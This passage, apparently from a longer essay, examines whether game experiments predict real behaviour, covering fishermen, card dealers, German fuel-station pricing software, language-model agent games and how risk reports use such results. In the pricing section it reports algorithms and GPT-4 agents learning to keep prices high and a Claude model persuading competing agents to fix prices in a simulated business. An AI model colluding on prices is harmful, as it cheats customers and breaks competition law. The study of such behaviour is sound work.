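This result is a reason not to expect a strong relationship, and the earlier studies didn't find one either. But it doesn't show that the true correlation is zero. Detecting a correlation of 0.14 with 80% probability takes about 400 people, and each participant faced only one of the five situations, so testing all five that well would take about 2,000.

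### Fishermen in Brazil and the Netherlands

One of the seven clear successes is also about a shared resource. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied fishermen in Brazil who live mainly from fishing grounds that are open to everyone. The fishermen played a public goods game and chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Those who contributed more to the common pool, and those who were more patient, used gear that did less damage, such as traps with holes large enough for young shrimp to escape.

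Patience predicted the fishermen's gear but not their contributions in the game. This makes sense, because sparing young shrimp benefits fishermen only later, while the game offered no future benefit. The link between gear and game choices is only a correlation, and something else in the fishermen's lives could have influenced both. *Ode to the Sea* (2016) reports that fishermen who work in groups cooperate more in games than those who work alone, so the games may partly measure habits learned at work.

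A Dutch experiment had the opposite result. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2010), in *From the lab to the field*, worked with customers of a commercial trout pond. Groups of four fished for six periods of 40 minutes, and each person could catch up to two fish per period. For every fish a person left uncaught, each of the other three received €2. If all four had caught nothing, each would have earned €72.

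To measure cooperation, the experimenters compared these 11 groups with eight that fished without the payments. The paid groups evidently didn't limit their fishing, since they caught at least as many fish and cast their rods 0.63 times a minute, compared with 0.59 in the unpaid groups.

The experimenters then had students and fishermen play a version on paper, where each virtual fish was worth €1 to the player who caught it, or €0.50 to each of the others if that player left it alone.

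| Setting | Groups | How players could cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 8 | Give up money | Cooperated at first, then less |
| Fishermen in the pond's restaurant | 8 | Give up money | Cooperated more than the students |
| Fishermen on paper, while fishing at the pond | 7 | Give up money | Cooperated more than in the restaurant |
| Fishermen paid for fish that others left | 11 | Fish less | No cooperation |
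| Fishermen whose later quota depended on the fish they left | 8 | Fish less | No cooperation |

By elimination, Stoop and colleagues attribute the difference to the activity itself, with the fishermen willing to give up money for others but not to fish less. The fishermen were at least as cooperative as students, and being outdoors didn't make them selfish. Restraint also wasn't a worse bargain at the pond. In the game on paper, giving up €1 brought the others €1.50 in total. At the pond, leaving a fish brought them €6, and the 20 fishermen who put a price on their first fish valued it at €3.50 on average, so each euro's worth of restraint brought the others about €1.70.

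In the last setting, six of the eight groups had some of their quota left at the end. They had fished hard throughout but failed to catch everything, so counting only the remaining fish would wrongly suggest restraint. Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2015) conclude in *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game* that the fishermen's effort fits the selfish equilibrium.

In *Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment* (2011), the same three economists let participants at the pond punish or reward one another. This usually raises cooperation in laboratory games, but it didn't in this experiment.

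The Brazilian and Dutch results are compatible because the studies tested different predictions. Fehr and Leibbrandt tested whether the more cooperative players were also the more careful fishermen, while Stoop and colleagues tested whether people cooperated as much at the pond as on paper. Researchers can use a game to rank people correctly by how cooperative they are and still be unable to predict how much any of them will cooperate in the field.

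### What the laboratory adds

In a well-known critique, Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that laboratories tend to make people look kinder than they are. They write a person's satisfaction with an action as

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v),

where a is the action, v is the amount at stake, n is the strength of social norms and s is how closely others are watching. W is the satisfaction from wealth, and M is the moral cost or benefit. Being watched makes a selfish action more costly morally but doesn't change the money. If an experimenter is recording every choice, people should therefore act less selfishly than they would unobserved. Levitt and List add that moral concerns, context, stakes and the kind of people who volunteer can also differ between the laboratory and the field.

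Levitt and List cite an experiment in which people could share $10 with a stranger. Under ordinary conditions, 46% gave at least $3, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. They acknowledge that other experiments cast doubt on this result.

List studied sports-card dealers in the laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although they could have handed over worse ones. List then sent buyers to the show, where the dealers didn't know they were being studied. There, a higher offer had little effect on quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. The dealers' apparent generosity seems to have come largely from concern for their reputations.

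Colin Camerer replied in 2011 in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*. He argued that most experiments are meant to show how behavior depends on conditions such as stakes and anonymity, which an experimenter can vary in the laboratory without reproducing any particular market. He also reviewed studies in which laboratory conditions closely matched the field and found no replicated case in which the laboratory result failed to carry over.

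The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a close match between laboratory and field. The trout pond experiment had the same kind of participants as the laboratory game and a similar trade-off, so Levitt and List's supporters can call the differing results a failure of the laboratory. Camerer's supporters can answer that writing down a number is a different activity from fishing. But if a game has to reproduce the field activity itself, it loses much of its advantage as a cheap substitute. Responding to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List conclude that strong claims will have to wait for more field experiments that bridge the laboratory and the field.

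Levitt and List expect their critique to matter most when a choice has a strong moral side. Among the language-model games, it therefore applies more to GovSim, where overfishing harms the whole group, than to El Farol. For El Farol, differences between the game and the field in the decision and its rewards are probably a bigger problem than players trying to behave well.

### Pricing algorithms and German fuel stations

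The best-known comparison between simulated software and a real market is about prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers. Each program took the latest prices as input, chose its next price from a short list and learned from the resulting profit. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

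Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1. With two sellers, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the second cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had apparently learned to punish undercutting.

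Critics questioned how long the programs took to settle, which was about 850,000 rounds in the main example. A fuel station that changed its price ten times a day would need more than 230 years to go through that many, though Calvano and colleagues point out that sellers can train programs in simulation before using them.

The choice of algorithm also affects prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that prices stay high when a program learns only from the price it charged. If it also works out what it would have earned at other prices, the market becomes much more competitive. High prices therefore result from a particular way of learning, which sellers may not use.

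*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) then examined a real market, German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt shifts in the number of price changes, their size or the speed of response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

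A station might also buy software because it already expects higher margins. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from adoption at the brand's other stations, since a decision at company headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

| Local market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations, on average | About 9% higher |
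| Station without a local competitor | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 28% higher |

This pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasting alone, because that should also benefit a station without competitors. The pattern fits the simulation's prediction that prices rise when competing programs respond to each other. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which might reflect learning.

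But a year at ten price changes a day gives a program only about 3,650 rounds, less than half a percent of what the simulated programs needed. If the German software learned to keep prices high, it must have learned faster, been trained before deployment or used a different method. It may not have learned at all, since a fixed rule that always matches a rival's price cut within minutes also makes undercutting pointless. Assad and colleagues also inferred adoption from pricing behavior, so they may have counted some stations that changed their pricing policy without buying software.

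The simulation thus predicted the direction of the effect but not necessarily its cause. The predicted size is hard to check because Δ measures how far profits have moved toward the monopoly level, and a 28% rise in margins doesn't show how close the stations came to that level.

The objection about learning time doesn't apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in a similar simulated market. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, although their prompts didn't mention collusion. Prices were lower when the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

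In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported a more explicit case, in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, messaged competing agents and persuaded them to fix prices. Both results come from simulations. A field study like the fuel-station one would need margins from shops whose owners let a language model set prices, and ideally the prompts as well, because one sentence in a prompt can change the price.

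### Matching the total but not the individuals

A simulation might match the German margins for the wrong reason. With language models, researchers can check for this by examining individual agents in the population. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeated a large human experiment in which each player played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors. In the main version, 625 agents occupied a grid with about four neighbors each. The agents chose between "green" and "brown", labels meant to make the game harder to recognize.

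Nine open-weight models produced very different amounts of cooperation. For the rest of the analysis, the researchers used Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. Its agents started out cooperative, became less so and then leveled off, much as people had. Some of this agreement comes from choosing the closest match among nine models.

The individual players were less alike. The table shows how often they cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in parentheses. In two of the four versions, the experimenters changed everyone's neighbors each round.

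| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbors | 36.8% (17.0 points) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbors | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbors | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbors | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Some people cooperated often and others rarely, while most agents on the grid behaved much alike. The paper also compares the human results with hypothetical players who all cooperate at random, at the average human rate. These random players matched the variation among people better than Llama 4 did on the uneven network with fixed neighbors and on the grid with changing neighbors. They had the advantage of a rate taken from the human data, but they had no strategy.

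On the fixed grid, after a player had defected, having more cooperative neighbors also had opposite effects on agents and people. A policy of telling players about cooperative neighbors could therefore help one group and harm the other, even though the two groups' overall cooperation rates looked similar before the policy.

Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the simulated totals follow the rises and falls in the human totals more closely on the fixed networks. The change also reduced the mismatch in how players responded to neighbors, but didn't eliminate it. A researcher can therefore improve the fit to a total by adding random choices, without finding the rule that people follow.

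A bar game and a real service could have equal overload rates for different reasons. To confirm that the mechanism is the same, a researcher would also have to compare how individual agents respond after a crowded round and how much they differ from one another.

### Participants, decisions and incentives

A game should predict field behavior better when its participants, decision and incentives all match those in the field, but the cases so far don't fit this expectation perfectly.

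| Case | Same participants | Same decision | Same incentives | Did the result carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian fishermen | Yes | No | No | Yes, for which fishermen are more careful |
| Dutch fishermen | Same customers | No | Similar | No |
| Sports-card dealers | Yes | Yes | No, reputation mattered more at the show | Only when reputation was at stake |
| Seven games and five staged situations | Yes | No | No | No |
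| Pricing algorithms | Unknown | Yes | Similar | Yes, for direction |

Five cases can't establish a rule, but they show that having the same participants isn't enough for a game to predict behavior in the field. Dutch fishermen and card dealers changed their behavior when the activity or the incentives changed. The two successful experiments made modest predictions. One predicted which people would be more careful and the other predicted whether prices would rise, but neither predicted the level of care or prices.

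This weakens the argument that a language-model game must be informative because it uses the same software as deployment. These games match deployment most closely in their participants, but even the participants usually lack the scaffold that deployed agents have. The next table scores five of these games on how closely they match a deployment where agents share an online service or files.

| Game | Same participants | Same decision | Same incentives |
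|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson's bar | Model only | No, agents rarely choose whether to use a service at all | No, staying away can pay |
| Johnson's seven small models | Model only, with outside code choosing | No | No, attempts are free |
| GovSim's fishery | Model only | No, a request quota refills after overuse | Partly, since restraint helps everyone later |
| Hasan and BusiReddyGari's philosophers | Model only | Close, for agents that each lock two files | Close, if one owner wants the most total work |
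| Ezaki and colleagues' roads | Model only | Close, for agents choosing between two equal servers | Close, since both want less delay |

By this measure, the El Farol games are among the weakest candidates for predicting crowding on real services, and the road game is probably the best. Its weakness is that a service's software often picks the server, leaving the agent nothing to decide. Where agents do choose, the road game predicts that more of them will stay on the crowded server if the operator warns them that many others are about to switch to the quieter one. The operator could test this by sending the warning on randomly chosen days and comparing the delays.

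## Use in risk reports, forecasts and policy

An operator could test the road game's prediction in a few weeks, but people who write risk reports, forecasts and rules often have to decide how much to rely on a game's predictions before anyone has run such a test.

Analysts and policymakers can use a game simulation to illustrate a danger, to prove that a failure is possible, or to estimate how often the failure will happen. A single run can prove that a failure is possible, but the reliability of an estimate depends on how closely the game matches the deployment.

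### How risk reports cite games

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses games in the first two ways. Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote it for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. The foundation's announcement, *New Report* (2025), presents the report as a basis for policymakers to work from.

Hammond and colleagues use GovSim, the commons game, as an illustration in their report. They write that even the most advanced models kept the shared resource alive only 54% of the time, and that without extra protections such systems may replicate or accelerate the overuse of common resources. Because they say "may", this is not a forecast, but a hurried reader could mistake the 54% for the survival rate of real resources managed by agents.

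To show that agents with a shared goal can still get in each other's way, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. This result doesn't predict the failure rate in real traffic, because the researchers gave the two models conflicting rules on purpose.

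Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, and they list contamination and the gap between test tasks and real ones among the problems with evaluating groups of agents. They also point out that a simulation has to be realistic enough to predict anything and simple enough to analyze. These caveats are in other chapters, so a policymaker who reads only the GovSim case study won't see them.

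Later documents can cite the report without relying on any game simulation. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes from it a classification of failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. This use is safe because the classification doesn't depend on the report's percentages.

The classification also affects what a risk report should predict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination among agents that share a goal to lessen as models improve, but they warn that better models could make conflict worse. Eleven coding agents with one owner mostly risk miscoordination, so better models could help them. The same improvement could do harm among a thousand agents with different owners, which may be in conflict over the same service.

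Some researchers draw policy conclusions directly from their own games. Mori and Johnson conclude that language models' behavior is not safe enough for infrastructure. A risk report could cite their result more fairly by saying that, in four-player games, older large models overloaded a two-place resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with the 57% expected at the symmetric equilibrium. That wording is less alarming than a comparison with coin flips and shows how small the game was.

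### The advice to run identical firmware

Johnson goes further and advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap firmware. He calls his central finding "immediately actionable". He discloses that he co-founded a company that advises on AI deployment, and says he didn't develop the findings for it or receive funding from it.

The advice is based on the lowest level of his technology ladder, where the players are weighted coins, here with a 2/7 chance of going, although he calls them identical language models in his table of levels. He comes closest to isolating the effect of diversity at the levels where players also learn. There, different models do better than identical ones, even when places are scarce.

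A city would have to accept several further assumptions before following the advice.

| Assumption | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| The firmware has the right weight for its coin | The devices in Johnson's scenario know neither the number of cars nor the number of stations |
| Both numbers stay the same | If the fleet grows to 14 cars and the weight stays at 2/7, overload rises from 32% to 81% |
| The cars flip their coins independently | Cars that use the same random numbers all arrive together |
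| Every car wants to charge in every round | A car with a full battery doesn't, and one with an empty battery can't wait |
| Owners leave the firmware alone | Under the game's payoffs, a car that always goes wins 45% of rounds, and one that flips the coin wins 29% |
| A third car spoils charging for all | At a real station, it waits or drives on |
| The city cares only about overload | The coins leave both stations empty in 9% of rounds and one empty in 27% |

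Counting overloads can hide a failure of the third assumption. If all seven cars use the same random numbers, they all go in 2/7 of rounds, so overload occurs in 29% of rounds. This is slightly less often than when the cars randomize independently, so by the measure behind the advice, this fleet looks better than the one Johnson recommends. But in every overload all seven cars show up at the two stations, and in all the other rounds both stations are empty.

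Simple firmware could do better than the coin by having the cars take turns, two in each round. This would never overload the stations and would keep both in use. Independent coin flips fill only 77% of the charging slots, even if two cars always get to charge when more than two arrive. To take turns, each car would need a number and access to a shared clock, but not a language model or constant contact with a coordinator.

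Johnson's advice to invest in diverse models that learn when there are five stations has a similar weakness. If seven cars each flipped a fair coin, they would overload five stations only 6% of the time, so the models could reduce overload by at most six percentage points compared with coin flips.

Advice to make every device identical also seems to contradict warnings about populations built on one model. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying agents and their underlying models, because agents with the same model can share failures, security holes and biases. Reid and colleagues call this danger monoculture collapse.

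Both can be right, because "identical" means different things. Mori and Johnson argue that players who share a random policy are safe as long as their draws are independent, while players who reason alike from the same history tend to move together. Copies of one language model may not act independently, as the 50 agents that kept crowding onto one road showed. If a city took "identical firmware" to mean seven copies of one language model, it would therefore get the kind of population that the warnings describe. Even simple coin-flipping firmware could have a bug that stops all seven cars at once, a risk that the game leaves out.

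### Grading the bar game

Two recent tools can help a reader judge how strong a conclusion a simulation supports. The first comes from Reid and colleagues, whose work the Australian government supported. They describe simulation as the main method of testing before deployment, but they expect simplified scenarios to give only "initial clues" about how agents behave. They ask five questions about any assessment, each about a different kind of validity. The table applies these questions to Mori and Johnson's four-player bar game.

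| Kind of validity | Question | Grade for the bar game |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover the cases that matter? | Poor: it has no queues, retries or changing demand |
| Criterion | Do its results match a trusted measure or a real outcome? | Unknown: nobody has compared its overload rates with those of deployed agents |
| Construct | Does it measure what it claims to measure? | Weak: players who choose well still overload the bar in 57% of rounds |
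| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Weak: wording, rules and group size can change such results greatly |
| Consequential | What happens if people act on it and it is wrong? | Little if they only monitor a service, much more if they ban a type of model |

Reid and colleagues also list five simplifications that weaken external validity, and the bar game has four of them: few possible actions, a toy scenario, a short run and tidy feedback. Their safety factor for simulated failure rates doesn't apply to the game, because they intend it for simulations of a specific real system, and they say toy scenarios are never meant to model one.

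The second tool is a scale for judging whether a simulation explains anything. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) describes a model by four parts: the simulation S, the target phenomenon T, the modeler's intent I and the evidence E. Each level of the scale adds a part.

- Level 0 has only a simulation, with no defined phenomenon to reproduce.
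- Level 1 defines the phenomenon precisely and reproduces it.
- Level 2 adds a hypothesis about the cause and states which parts of the simulation stand for which parts of the world.
- Level 3 adds evidence that could, in principle, show the hypothesis to be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues place games that test what language models can do at Level 1. A Level 1 model can be useful for exploring ideas, so they don't consider a low level a defect. But they argue such a model can't show what would happen under a new policy, because it doesn't identify what causes the result.

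The bar game fits Level 1 as a test of six models. It defines overload exactly and produces it, but the runs are hard to reproduce because most of the model names don't include a date.

It reaches Level 2 as a claim about infrastructure. In Mori and Johnson's mapping, each player controls a device or a data center that needs one unit of a resource, and overload stands for events such as grid instability. They also propose correlated choices as the cause. Their measure of correlation is the sort of evidence that Level 3 requires, but it was close to zero in the groups that overloaded the bar most. The scale requires only that such evidence exist, so a generous grader could award Level 3 to an explanation that the evidence doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Level 3 should distinguish better between strong and weak evidence.

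Neither tool produces a probability. Zhao and colleagues say that predictive models would need a separate scale, because a model can predict well without explaining anything. For example, a barometer reading helps forecast rain without causing it.

### What a game adds to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that agent overload will become frequent on a service within two years. The forecaster needs to define "frequent" in advance, for example as the service refusing more than 5% of agents' requests for lack of capacity in at least 20 hours a month.

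An experimenter then has the models that use this service play a game. The forecaster believes that the game would show overload with probability 0.9 if the service is heading for frequent overload, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. The game does show overload. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66,

or about 27%. The ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, measures the strength of the evidence. It multiplies the odds, which rise from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4.

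All these inputs are illustrative, and the 0.6 deserves the most scrutiny. It is high because games like El Farol often produce overload for reasons unrelated to the service, such as the payoff rule. If the forecaster raised it to 0.85, the same result would move the forecast only from 20% to 21%, because a game that almost always shows overload is a poor warning of a real one.

With the original inputs, a game without overload would be more informative than one with it. The probability of a game without overload is 0.1 if frequent overload is coming and 0.4 if it isn't, so seeing one would lower the forecast from 20% to about 6%. Researchers who publish only the games that go wrong therefore leave out their more useful results.

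A field trial could move the forecast much further. Suppose the operator lets real agents from many owners use a small, separate part of the service for a month. If the probability of overload in the trial is 0.8 when trouble is coming and 0.1 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 8. Overload in the trial would then raise the forecast from 27% to 75%, and no overload would lower it to about 8%.

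This calculation treats the game and the trial as independent, which is reasonable if they could go wrong for different reasons. It would not be reasonable for ten bar games that use the same payoffs and leave out the same features, because they could all mislead in the same way. Multiplying ten ratios of 1.5 would raise a 20% forecast to 94%, even though the tenth game would add almost no evidence to the first nine.

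The game doesn't supply the 20% either. A forecaster could start from the operator's records and the growth of demand, then adjust for how rarely game results have carried over to the field. Expert opinion is another possible source, but general remarks are hard to convert into a probability for one service. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert suspects that people will lose track of millions of interacting agents, and another comment describes multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst of other risks.

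### Acting early or waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Acting on game results is most justified where the first real failure would do great harm. Field data on overload may not exist until a service has failed. Waiting for that data is tolerable for a code repository that recovers in a few hours, but much less so for a power grid or a hospital's wireless network, one of Johnson's examples. Games are inexpensive, and researchers can run them before anyone deploys a large population of agents.

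Even an inaccurate simulation can help people prepare. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project with a university's emergency planning team. The planners didn't trust the simulations to make predictions but found them useful for brainstorming. When a simulated evacuation looked wrong, it reminded them of concerns they hadn't written down, such as wheelchair ramps. Their trust grew after a simulation matched what they knew of a real graduation ceremony. A bar game could likewise prompt an operator to ask what happens when every agent retries at once.

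A vivid result can lead a regulator to target the wrong cause. A regulator who took the gap between large and small models at face value might keep large models away from shared services. If retry rules cause most of the congestion, this would leave the problem in place while everyone believed it was solved. Companies would also have to keep complying long after the models in the experiment were no longer in use.

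Zhao and colleagues give two older examples of models that people used beyond their purpose. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that advice to players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma might also serve national leaders. Later critics observed that the dilemma had explained little of interest to social scientists, despite more than 16,000 articles about it since 1960. In the second example, governments quickly used Imperial College London's Covid-19 model to choose policies, though Zhao and colleagues say it may have been adequate only for illustration.

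The Covid-19 example is less one-sided than it is made to sound, because governments had to decide within days and waiting for a better model would have done harm too. Operators of most online services, though, can collect plenty of evidence before a disaster by examining their logs, running a load test or trying a new limit on a few accounts. Policymakers therefore rarely have to choose between trusting a toy game and waiting for a catastrophe.

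### Monitoring, pilots and mandates

A decision needs more evidence when the measure is expensive or hard to reverse. If a measure costs c and would prevent a loss of L from frequent overload, it pays for itself when the probability of frequent overload is above c/L. The figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor refusals and retries | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
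| Pilot new request limits on some accounts | $250,000 | $1 million | 25% |
| Require the limits on every service | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |

Evidence should change a decision only if it moves the forecast across the threshold for that decision. Monitoring is already worthwhile at the forecaster's initial 20%, so the operator doesn't need a game to justify it. The game raises the forecast to 27%, just enough to change the decision about the pilot. Only the field trial, which raises the forecast to 75%, would justify the mandate.

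A plausible account of how overload could arise is enough to justify monitoring, and a game or a short calculation about retries can provide one. Monitoring also produces the data that would settle later questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, an announcement from September 2026, lists several measures of this kind: standard identities for agents, sandboxes where agents interact, continuous monitoring and incident reports. None of them depends on a game's percentages being right. The list also includes liability rules and insurance, which require more evidence, because an insurer has to know how often overload happens and what it costs before setting a premium.

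A company can adopt some limits on agents without a forecast because it can loosen them the next day if they turn out to be too strict. For example, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's framework for managed agents caps how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work to other agents.

A pilot needs better evidence than monitoring does, because a pilot can disrupt people's work. The game's result should at least hold when the wording changes and when ordinary retry code is added. Reid and colleagues add a stage between simulation and pilot, in which the agents run under realistic constraints but in isolation from real services. They warn that staff often supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise the full deployment, which can hide coordination problems. A pilot without visible problems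 is therefore weaker evidence of safety if engineers stepped in whenever a queue grew.

Before mandating a measure, a regulator needs evidence that it works, even if overload is highly likely. That evidence needs to cover more than one service, because a limit that helps a code repository might only move the congestion elsewhere. The best evidence would be a trial in which some services or groups of accounts adopt the measure and comparable ones don't. A rule that favors particular models would have to meet a higher standard, because the next version may behave differently. Such a rule could lapse after a year unless the regulator renews it based on results from the models then in use.
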